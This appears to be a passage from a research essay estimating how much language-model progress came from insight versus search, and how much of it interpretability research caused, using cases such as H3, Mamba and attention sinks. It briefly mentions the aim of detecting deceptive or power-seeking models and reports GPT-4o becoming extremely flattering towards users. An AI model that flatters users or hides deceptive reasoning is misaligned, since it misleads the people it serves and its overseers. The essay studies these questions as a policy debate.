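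An unweighted count gives quite different results. There are seven innovations if SwiGLU, rotary encoding, normalization and the learning-rate schedule count separately, so each is worth 14%. The source rule classes the transformer and rotary encoding as insight-driven, while the trial-count rule classes rotary encoding and SwiGLU that way. The table codes Chinchilla as search-driven, along with the three innovations not yet classified.

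| Rule | Share weighted by gain | Share of innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 73% | 29% |
| Trial count | 1% | 29% |

The count is the same under both rules because two of the seven innovations count as insight under each. The weighted share falls sharply because rotary encoding, the clearest case of insight, has only about 1% of the weight, and SwiGLU has less than half a percent. These figures come from dividing the 3% for the four later changes in proportion to the logarithms of their separate gains. If Chinchilla counts as insight under the source rule, the two shares in the first row rise to 89% and 43%.

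The count changes less than the gain-weighted share, but that doesn't make it a safer measure. It depends on how finely the coder divides the list, and it gives a new learning-rate schedule the same weight as the transformer. Weighting by gain fixes both problems but makes the answer depend on a single historical judgement.

A coder could try to avoid that judgement by classifying each of the transformer's changes separately, such as removing recurrence, adding several attention heads and scaling the attention scores. But each change would then need its own gain, and Gundlach and colleagues measured only the total gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

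### How firm the 72% is

The transformer's weight depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by a factor of roughly 130,000. The table shows how the total and the transformer's share change when one input changes and the rest stay fixed.

| Changed input | Total gain | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360 | 72% |
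| Gap between the exponents 25% smaller | 485 | 63% |
| Gap between the exponents 25% larger | 35,860 | 78% |
| Mixture of experts worth 7-fold | about 11,800 | 63% |
| Mixture of experts worth 20-fold | about 33,600 | 56% |
| Four later changes worth 10-fold | about 26,000 | 58% |

The exponent rows keep the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations and change only the slope beyond them. The total varies 74-fold between these two rows, but the transformer's share moves by only 15 points, since logarithms compress large differences. If the slope changes without keeping those losses fixed, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. Gundlach and colleagues think this second test is less informative, because it also changes the losses they measured.

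The figures for mixture of experts come from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which cites one study with a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Either figure would make mixture of experts the second-largest item, ahead of Chinchilla, and a coder would need to find out how its inventors came up with it. The last row follows an objection by a commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, who pointed out that mostly the same later changes had made a 124-million-parameter model about ten times more efficient. Some improvements may not show up in a model of 3 million parameters.

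The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each model family and found that a second LSTM layer made results worse, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho agrees that the study makes a good case for gains that grow with scale, which earlier estimates, including his own, mostly left out. He objects to relying on one study that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, because the advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

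The transformer has much less weight in the 2024 estimate. Ho and colleagues found that it gave a 9.6-fold gain (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), about 23% of the logarithm of the total gain. They put Chinchilla scaling at 2- to 4-fold, or 7% to 14%. The rest, about two thirds, comes from innovations that the formula doesn't identify, so nobody can code them and most of the insight share is unknown. With these weights, recoding the transformer moves the insight share by 23 points instead of 72.

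### Gains that overlap

Adding the logarithms of the gains assumes that the gains multiply, and in the ablations they did not. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern transformer over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later changes, which gave a 1.33-fold gain together, compared with the 3.55-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

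Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing one innovation in a modern transformer to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, undoing the innovation may hurt performance more than introducing it originally helped, so ablations can exaggerate how much each innovation contributed.

At this small scale, the shares depend heavily on which innovations lose the overlap. If all the separate gains shrink in proportion, the four later changes account for 41% of the logarithm of the total gain and the step from the LSTM for 59%. If we use the joint measurements, the four changes account for 14% and the step from the LSTM for 86%. The joint measurements are also uncertain, because they come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give a 2.7-fold gain for the four changes and a 5.9-fold gain for the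 whole advantage over the LSTM, which would reduce the share of the step from the LSTM to 44%.

### Gains that grow with scale

The 7.9-fold advantage applies at a loss of 5.3 and rises to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the same problem in computer vision, where choosing a hard target instead of an easy one can change the measured pace of progress about tenfold. An old design may need enormous computation to reach a hard target, or may never reach it.

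The weights also change with scale. If the other gains stay at 2.6-fold, Gundlach and colleagues' curves and their formula for Chinchilla scaling imply roughly the following shares.

| Training computation | Transformer | Chinchilla | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| 1.3 × 10²² operations | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 61% | 29% | 10% |

Chinchilla's share grows because Kaplan's recipe gets worse as models get larger. The last row assumes that developers would otherwise have kept following the recipe, which is doubtful because larger training runs would have made the mistake easier to notice. Coding the transformer as insight and everything else as search gives an insight share of 82%, 72% or 61%, depending on which models are considered.

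Scale also complicates the question of who should get credit for the gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold with the computation typical of 2017, and well over 1,000-fold with that of 2023. In logarithmic terms, about two fifths of the later figure appeared because developers trained bigger models, with no new idea about the architecture. If the transformer's inventors get credit for all of it, the size of their contribution depends on how much other people later spent on computation.

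An innovation's coding may change along with its weight. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a huge margin, so if researchers had missed the transformer in 2017, they would probably have found it soon afterwards. If so, as computation grows, the transformer becomes a larger part of the total but, under the delay rule, less clearly insight-driven. A coder who weights it by its gain in 2023 should perhaps also consider how hard it would have been to find in 2023.

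Other changes may also have growing advantages. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture whose efficiency gain increases with scale. Its 7.4-billion-parameter version matches a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about 20 times less computation. If designs like this spread, an insight share measured in 2030 might depend mostly on how a coder classifies them.

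### The choice of a starting point

The rate of progress depends on which older model one compares with. For example, if each mixture-of-experts transformer in a series is trained with more computation than the last but is otherwise unchanged, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers trained on the same budget stays at 2-fold.

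Steven Byrnes uses this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to explain why the 2024 estimate looks so fast. Suppose the transformer was N times more efficient than the LSTM in 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the larger scale of 2025. Ho and colleagues' method would record a further tenfold algorithmic improvement, even if nobody had changed the algorithms since 2018.

The starting point also determines which innovation's coding matters most. If we start from an early transformer sized by Kaplan's recipe, the transformer no longer counts toward the total gain, which falls to about 9.6-fold. Chinchilla scaling then makes up 58% of the logarithm of that gain, so its coding matters most, and that coding depends on whether a measured regularity counts as understanding. If we start from a modern transformer without mixture of experts, adding mixture of experts is the only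 gain left, so the insight share is either 0% or 100%, depending on how we code it.

The later starting points are arguably more relevant to future research, because LSTMs have already been replaced. But they leave out the transformer, which any account of how deep learning got to where it is should include.

### What the totals leave out

Both totals cover pre-training, the initial stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. They omit post-training, which includes learning from human ratings and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though these models also cost more to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April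 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, as it had before. A total that stops in 2023 may therefore miss the most productive years.

Estimates that include some post-training are higher, though very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on models that reached a given capability with less computation than any before them. Ho's best guess in 2026 was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. These figures raise the total but can't be used to divide it among particular innovations.

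Data is the other large omission. Ho and colleagues' formula can't separate better data from better algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they considered the published estimate of up to 3-fold too uncertain. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

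On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum. These gains also overlap. The separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but improving both together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

If we add a 12-fold gain for data to the 3,360, the transformer's share falls from 72% to 55%. A further 10-fold gain for reasoning models would reduce it to 45%. Both figures assume that the gains multiply and that the 12-fold gain would hold at much larger scales, and there is some reason to doubt the second. Patel and Han think that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought cites a study which found that not filtering at all worked best, given enough computation.

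Data work would probably lower the insight share. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many of the historical improvements look like ones automated researchers could find just by training on different datasets and comparing the results. Finding improvements that way is search by selection. If all of the 12-fold gain from data work counts as search, the insight share can't exceed 77%, even if every other innovation counts as insight. But someone had to think of training a classifier to predict which documents would help, so data work needs coding case by case, like everything else.

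A measure of training efficiency also misses other kinds of improvement. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on a graphics chip, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Better normalization makes large training runs less likely to fail, and Patel and Han argue that architecture research has been valuable mainly for making large amounts of computation usable at all. Byrnes adds the methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. Some of these improvements came from detailed knowledge of hardware or of why training becomes unstable, so leaving them out may exclude insight-driven innovations as well as search-driven ones.

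### Candidates that failed

A rejected candidate leaves the best method unchanged, so its gain is 1 and the logarithm of its gain is 0, however much thought or computation went into it. Suppose researchers derive 10 candidates from theory and one works, while a blind search has to try 1,000 to find one equally good. The insight share is 50%, even though candidates from theory succeeded 100 times as often. The share would still be 50% if researchers had derived 10,000 candidates from theory and only one had worked.

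Ho and colleagues used published models, and Gundlach and colleagues tested components that had become common, so both studies draw on innovations that survived. As in the computer vision study, the computation they count excludes the runs used to rule out alternatives. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Some of those presumably had good reasons behind them but are missing from the record because they failed in larger tests.

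The opposite mistake, dropping an innovation that would have helped at large scale, is harder to detect. Such an innovation may look useless in a small experiment, and a team with limited compute will drop it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation could hide valuable algorithms this way. The scores would give the team no reason to continue, but it might persist if it had a strong theoretical reason to expect the gains to grow with scale.

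## What can an insight share tell us about capability gains from interpretability?

Interpretability is only one source of insight. For example, Su derived rotary encoding from a formula, and the Qwen team tried gates because gates had worked in older networks. The insight share is therefore an upper limit on how much past progress interpretability could have produced through understanding, and the true figure could be anywhere below it. People who looked at much the same innovations disagree about whether that figure is close to the limit or close to zero, partly because they mean different things by interpretability.

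### Two readings of one record

Potts holds that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. One of his examples is a method Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed in 2013 to trace a network's response back to parts of an image, which they used to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet. Another is a more recent discovery about how transformers recall earlier text, which led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. But he also counts informal analysis, based on intuition and rough experiments, as interpretability work, even if it looks nothing like what most interpretability researchers publish.

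The opposite reading appears in the comments on Nate Soares's 2023 forum post, *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*. One commenter argued that a successful interpretability tool would also be a debugging tool, and that debugging tools are known to speed up capability work. Another asked for a single substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and said the research had so far had practically no effect on capabilities. Other sceptics on the forum said that designs inspired by interpretability had not lasted as models grew.

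The table shows how much the answer depends on the definition of interpretability. It compares a narrow definition, which covers the reverse engineering of mechanisms inside trained networks, with the broad one that Potts prefers.

| Innovation | What its designers analysed | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's classifier | what parts of a trained network respond to | yes | yes |
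| H3, a state space model | how transformers recall earlier tokens | yes | yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | the losses of over 400 training runs | no | yes |
| Rotary encoding | the formula for attention | no | doubtful |
| SwiGLU | the scores of eight designs | no | only if comparing scores counts |

Shazeer compared the scores of eight designs and offered no account of why SwiGLU worked. SwiGLU is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all capability gains come from interpretability, unless comparing scores counts as interpretability. In that case every search would count, and the claim couldn't be false.

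The sceptic's request, by contrast, is strict, because an advance must be substantial, state-of-the-art and decisively influenced by interpretability. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier arguably qualifies, though it is a computer vision model from 2013. Most useful cases in engineering would fail this test, since several influences usually contribute to a design.

The narrow definition is more relevant to whether safety researchers should do and publish reverse engineering, since nobody in this debate is asking whether to keep scaling laws secret because they count as interpretability. Under that definition, none of the large items in Gundlach and colleagues' total for pre-training is documented as having drawn on interpretability. But their total stops in 2023 and measures only training computation. It would therefore omit contributions like those of state space models, which are attractive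 mainly because they generate text with less computation and handle long texts.

### From induction heads to H3

H3 is the best-documented case, and its inventors published enough numbers to estimate how much the interpretability-inspired part was worth. A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the state. If u_i is the input at position i, x_i the state and y_i the output, then

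x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

where A, B, C and D are matrices that are usually learned from data. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in attention it grows with the square. In 2022, however, state space models were clearly worse than transformers at modelling language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why. The team suspected that the difference came from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it, and used two artificial languages to check. Their research group at Stanford described this reasoning in a post a few weeks after the paper (Hazy Research, 2023).

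The idea behind those languages came from interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic had found attention heads in transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, such a head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". The researchers called these induction heads and argued that they account for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

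In the induction task, a special marker appears once in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. Associative recall uses several pairs. For example, given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the model must answer "2". The table shows the percentage accuracy of small two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are the earlier state space models.

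| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to supply both. Like attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token. It then combines them as

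Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and the two SSMs are state space models with different matrices A. In the example above, it can find the answer in four steps:

1. The shift model delays the keys, so the key for "a" is available when the model reads "2".
2. Multiplying that key by the value for "2" lets the value through only because the previous token was "a".
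3. The diagonal model stores the result for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" appears again, its query multiplies what is stored and releases "2".

The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of ordinary web text. It also built hybrids, in which two of the 12 layers used attention. The table gives the perplexities. The transformer's was 20.6.

| | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
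|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, the H3 design lowered perplexity by 3.0, which closed 88% of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. Two attention layers already supplied most of what H3 was designed to add, so in models that had them the design lowered perplexity by only 0.2, a difference small enough to be noise.

We can calculate a Shapley value from these four numbers. The total improvement, from 24.0 to 19.6, is 4.4. H3 contributes 3.0 if we credit it first and 0.2 if we credit it last, so its share is the average, 1.6, or 36%, and the attention layers get the other 64%. H3 contributed even less to the hybrid's lead over the transformer, which was 1.0 with H3 and 0.8 without it. Fu and colleagues called the hybrid's result surprising, so their analysis of recall had apparently not led them to expect it.

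Even the 36% overstates interpretability's contribution, because H3's structure also came from linear attention, and associative recall was an older test that did not depend on induction heads. The recall tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on web text. Gated State Spaces did much worse than S4D on the induction task but slightly better on web text, where S4D's perplexity was 24.9.

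H3 would also have been hard to use at scale without FlashConv, the same team's faster method for running state space models on graphics chips. With it, H3 trained four to eight times faster than attention on long sequences. FlashConv came from knowledge of hardware and signal processing. Still, the finding about induction heads appears to have shaped H3's design. The team used it to choose tests, the tests showed which abilities were missing, and the new layer had a part for each one.

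### What happened to the design

Tri Dao, Dan Fu and Christopher Ré of the H3 team also worked on Hyena, another architecture for very long texts. *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) presented Hyena as part of the same search for alternatives to the transformer. Mamba came later and was more successful.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the forum post on publishing interpretability research, explained how Mamba changed state space models. In earlier models, the matrices A and B stayed the same at every position, so a model couldn't update its state differently for important tokens. Mamba computes a number δ from each token. When δ is large, the model mostly overwrites its state with the new token, and when δ is close to 0, it keeps the old state. Mamba matched modern transformers in training efficiency and was much more efficient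 to run.

Chan noted that Mamba's inventors, like those of H3 and Hyena, cited mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration, and that they tested Mamba on an induction task. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability research has concrete effects on capabilities. He and Neel Nanda had previously argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, but he now thought that argument was substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved a large share of the credit, as measured by Shapley value, because people had studied models on toy tasks long before and the Mamba paper didn't use the measurements that the Anthropic team had introduced.

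Tri Dao co-led the H3 work, and *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post on his website, traces H3's shift model to a variant of induction heads from Anthropic's research. The shift model was an early form of the short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba popularised the modern version, which the post describes as a core component of most high-performing linear models, the family that includes state space models and linear attention.

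| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Induction heads to H3 | the 2022 paper, the team's post and the 2026 history |
| Induction heads to Hyena | the inventors cite the work as an inspiration, and three of them worked on H3 |
| Induction heads to Mamba | the inventors cite the work and use an induction task |
| H3 to Mamba's short convolution | the 2026 history |
| Short convolutions to current hybrids | the component is common, but nobody appears to have measured its share of their gains |

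Companies now use hybrids in large models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which combines linear layers with attention layers. The claim that inspired designs don't survive at scale therefore seems too strong, because at least one component survived for several years. *Mamba-3 Part 1* predicts that linear layers will mostly appear alongside attention in language models, since a fixed-size state can't store everything in a long text. This suggests the 0.2 in the second column of the H3 table may be more relevant to current models than the 3.0 in the first, although hybrids have changed a great deal since 2022.

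Mamba-3 dropped the short convolution. Its designers changed the recurrence and added simple learned offsets, and with these changes, restoring the convolution made the model slightly worse. Leaving it out made artificial recall tasks harder for small models to learn but did not hurt retrieval from real texts. The three main changes in Mamba-3 came from classical control theory and earlier work on state space models, not from reverse engineering. So the short convolution, interpretability's clearest contribution to this family of models, lasted about three years in the family's leading line before its designers replaced it.

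Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct case. They used mechanistic interpretability tools to locate bottlenecks in the internal signals of Mamba-family models, then multiplied those signals by a fixed number while the model was running. This raised performance by an average of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. The analysis identified what to change, which is closer to "decisively influenced" than anything in H3's history. It doesn't fully meet the sceptic's request, because an improvement to existing Mamba models is not necessarily an advance on the best models available.

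### Attention sinks and the Qwen gate

Potts's other main example is the study of attention sinks and unusually large values inside transformers, which he says has led to many fundamental improvements. One improvement does follow quite directly from this work. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that a model which discards old tokens to save memory breaks down once it discards the first few, and recovers if it keeps them. Someone who didn't know that models put a lot of attention on the first tokens would have had little reason to keep those in particular.

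The Qwen gate is a weaker example. Although it nearly removed the sink, the team gives other reasons for trying gates, and its measurements of attention come after its comparison of gate positions. The 2023 compression study that the team cites may have influenced the choice of candidates, but it isn't clear from the published record whether it did.

The clue from the team's earlier experiments counts as interpretability under the broad definition, because the team had learned something about how a model behaves. Under the narrow definition, interpretability's documented contribution is an explanation made after the fact. Such an explanation can speed up progress by persuading other developers to adopt the change or by suggesting the next one, but these benefits belong to later innovations, so a coder would need evidence from those innovations to count them.

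### Spillover as a product

Interpretability spillover is the part of capability progress that results from interpretability research. For past progress, it is the product of three fractions:

spillover = insight share × part of that insight owed to interpretability × part of that contribution that would not have arrived soon anyway

The table gives two illustrative calculations. The insight shares are the lowest and highest non-zero values obtained when the transformer and Chinchilla are each coded as either entirely insight or entirely search, and everything else is coded as search. The other values are guesses.

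| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Insight share | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Part owed to interpretability | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Part that would not have arrived soon anyway | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spillover | 0.1% | 8% |

For Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold efficiency gain, 8% of the logarithm is a gain of about 1.9-fold, and 0.1% is a gain of less than 1%. If efficiency had improved at a steady logarithmic rate over the 11 years to 2023, removing 8% of the logarithmic gain would have left developers about ten months behind in 2023, and removing 0.1% would have left them about four days behind. AI capabilities as a whole would have been delayed less, because computation would have kept growing.

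The high estimate is about 83 times the low one. The insight share accounts for a factor of 5.5, and the fraction of insights that came from interpretability accounts for a factor of 15. Finding out where insights came from would therefore improve an estimate of spillover more than refining the insight share would, even though the argument for publishing usually rests on the claim that detailed understanding has contributed little to progress.

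The fractions also depend on each other, so choosing them separately is a mistake. In the coding that gives an insight share of 16%, all of the insight is Chinchilla scaling, which counts entirely as interpretability under the broad definition and not at all under the narrow one. The second fraction is therefore 1 or 0, and with a third fraction of 0.3, the spillover is 4.8% or zero.

If a coder reclassifies the transformer from search to insight, the insight share rises to 88%. But if interpretability contributed nothing to the transformer's design, the second fraction falls from 1 to 0.18 under the broad definition and the spillover is still 4.8%. The historical judgement that determines the insight share therefore affects the spillover only if interpretability helped to produce the transformer, and there is no record that it did.

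Calculating spillover one innovation at a time is safer. A coder multiplies each innovation's weight by the fraction owed to interpretability and by the fraction that would not have arrived soon anyway, then adds up the results. This also avoids crediting interpretability with insights that came from algebra or hardware.

The third fraction is the hardest to estimate because it requires imagining what other people would have done. H3's shift model offers some evidence. *Mamba-3 Part 1* lists RWKV-4, a recurrent network from outside the Stanford group, as the other early model to use the idea, there called "token shift". Its description of RWKV-4 does not mention any influence from induction heads. If RWKV-4's developers came up with the idea independently, short convolutions would probably have spread without Anthropic's research, and the third fraction for that component would be small.

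"Soon" needs a definition too, since an insight that arrives six months early counts under a three-month limit but not under a one-year limit. Some people would object to the fraction altogether. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from an AI safety company, rejects the argument that pushing capabilities matters little if others are likely to do similar work shortly afterwards, and holds that accelerating progress towards dangerous AI requires a much higher standard of evidence. One weakness of the argument that others will do the work anyway is that two teams could both rely on it. If each would make the same discovery, either can truthfully say that stopping alone would change almost nothing, but if both stopped, the discovery might take years.

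### One more project, or better tools

The product describes the average effect of all past interpretability research. A researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know the marginal effect of one more paper.

If 1,000 past projects produced the whole ten-month effect in the high estimate, the average is about eight hours per project. But the effects of research are usually very uneven. If a single finding such as induction heads produced nearly all of the effect, the other 999 projects had almost none, and the eight-hour average doesn't describe any of the projects. A paper on how transformers recall text, which suggests a specific weakness in competing designs, has a higher expected effect than a paper on how a model stores one fact, but the historical average would give the same estimate for both.

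The returns to interpretability research may also fall, because once developers know that a model needs to recall earlier tokens, a second paper on recall helps them less. Returns may instead rise if findings combine into something that people can use for design.

Improvements in tools are a larger problem for extrapolating from the past, because a low insight share might only mean that the tools have been poor. Christopher Olah, who has led interpretability teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a comment on Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) that he expected interpretability to be useful for other purposes well before it sped up capabilities, since deliberate design would need a lot of progress to compete with ordinary methods. On this view, spillover stays close to zero for years and then grows, so we couldn't tell from a record of near-zero spillover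 whether growth was about to begin or would never come.

The number of candidates developers can test also matters. In the worked example, if insight raises both the mean and the spread of the gains, it adds 2.87 for a team that tests 20 candidates and 4.24 for a team that tests 1,000, because a larger search is more likely to find the best of a wide range of candidates. If insight raises only the mean, it adds 1 in both cases. If it only helps the team choose from a short list that they can test in full, as the algebra for the gate would have done, it adds nothing to the final result. As AI agents make experiments easier to run, the spillover from interpretability could rise if interpretability suggests new designs, or fall if it helps people choose among known ones.

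### Whether safety and capability need the same understanding

Some people think past shares are irrelevant, because anyone who understands a network well enough to make it safe can also improve it. In the thread on Soares's post, the commenter who compared interpretability tools to debuggers argued that safety and capabilities research can't be separated cleanly. Anyone who can see which part of a model causes an error can use that information to prevent deception or to raise a benchmark score.

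Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar premise in the discussion with Olah. In most of science and engineering, people build useful things by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately. If AI is like that, better understanding makes systems more likely to do what their builders want, and would be good to have even if capabilities also advanced faster.

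Olah responded to the worry that interpretability would accelerate capabilities by arguing that the existing approach to machine learning, including neural architecture search, is hard to compete with. A researcher may study a model for months and find where an extra component might help, while someone else tries a dozen changes without studying the model and gets a better result. At the time, Olah's best candidate for a capability success was a study that explained why image generators produced checkerboard patterns and how to avoid them. Olah pointed out that this helped make models do what people intended more than it improved a standard benchmark.

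Part of this now looks wrong, because architecture search turned out to do little better than random picks. Shah also argued that trial and error looks more effective than it is, because nobody sees the random combinations that failed. But the broader point has held up fairly well. Agents that write and run code have found many improvements by experiment, and there is no comparable list of improvements from reverse engineering.

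Checking a model for deception requires understanding what that particular model is doing, while designing a better architecture mostly requires understanding why one way of building models works better than another. This difference gives some reason to expect safety work to have limited spillover into capabilities. But studying particular models can also inform design. Researchers found induction heads by studying trained transformers, and other people used the finding to design a new layer.

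The sceptical commenter on Soares's post proposed that researchers settle such questions by applying a safety method to a model and measuring whether its safety score and its general capability score improve. This would work for something like the adjustment that Mohan and colleagues made, but it would not have worked for induction heads, because the original finding changed no model's benchmark score and only affected capabilities later, through H3.

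### The safety gain and the decision to publish

Even a reliable estimate of spillover would not determine whether interpretability research is worthwhile, because that also depends on the size of the safety benefit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that dealing with the risk of deceptive or power-seeking AI will require seeing inside models much more clearly than we can today. Without that ability, nobody can detect a model's deceptive thinking as it happens, and it is hard even to establish how serious the danger is.

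*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* takes the opposite view, that anything people hope to do with interpretability, including detecting deception, is probably better done without it. Potts defends the field but partly agrees. In August 2025, he could not point to a success story in safety, and he believed that most gains had come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and building sound software around models. His example was GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, they did not use any analysis of its internals.

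If Potts is right that interpretability has had large effects on capabilities and few on safety, the case for it as safety research is currently weak. He recommends that the field produce more concrete improvements to models and rely less on safety as its purpose. That is sensible advice for a scientific field, but following it would also increase spillover into capabilities, so someone who funds interpretability only for safety might not welcome it.

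Hubinger argued that acceleration can be acceptable if it changes which methods people use. If better understanding made a safer route to advanced AI faster than the alternatives, developers who care only about speed would take it, which could be an improvement even though they would arrive sooner. The forum moderator Raemon worried about partial understanding, where developers know enough to build something powerful but not enough to control it. Shah thought this possible but gave it less weight because it requires more assumptions about where the field stands.

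Whether to publish interpretability research is a separate question from whether to do it. People who favour publishing point out that few researchers work on interpretability and many work on capabilities, so a paper is likely to help the smaller group proportionally more. Secrecy also makes it harder to find errors and train newcomers. Soares would prefer researchers to share their insights within a network whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* concludes that there is no general answer.

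The earlier figures show why a single publication policy would suit interpretability papers badly. If the total is split evenly among 1,000 projects, the average paper brought algorithmic progress forward by about six minutes in the low estimate and eight hours in the high one. A typical paper would only have to help safety more than that much extra preparation time would have, and many papers could do so if they help safety at all. In the high estimate, a finding responsible for most of the total would have to help more than several months of extra preparation. Researchers who discover a general mechanism, especially one that rival architectures lack, therefore have more reason to think carefully about publishing than those who apply a known method to a new model.
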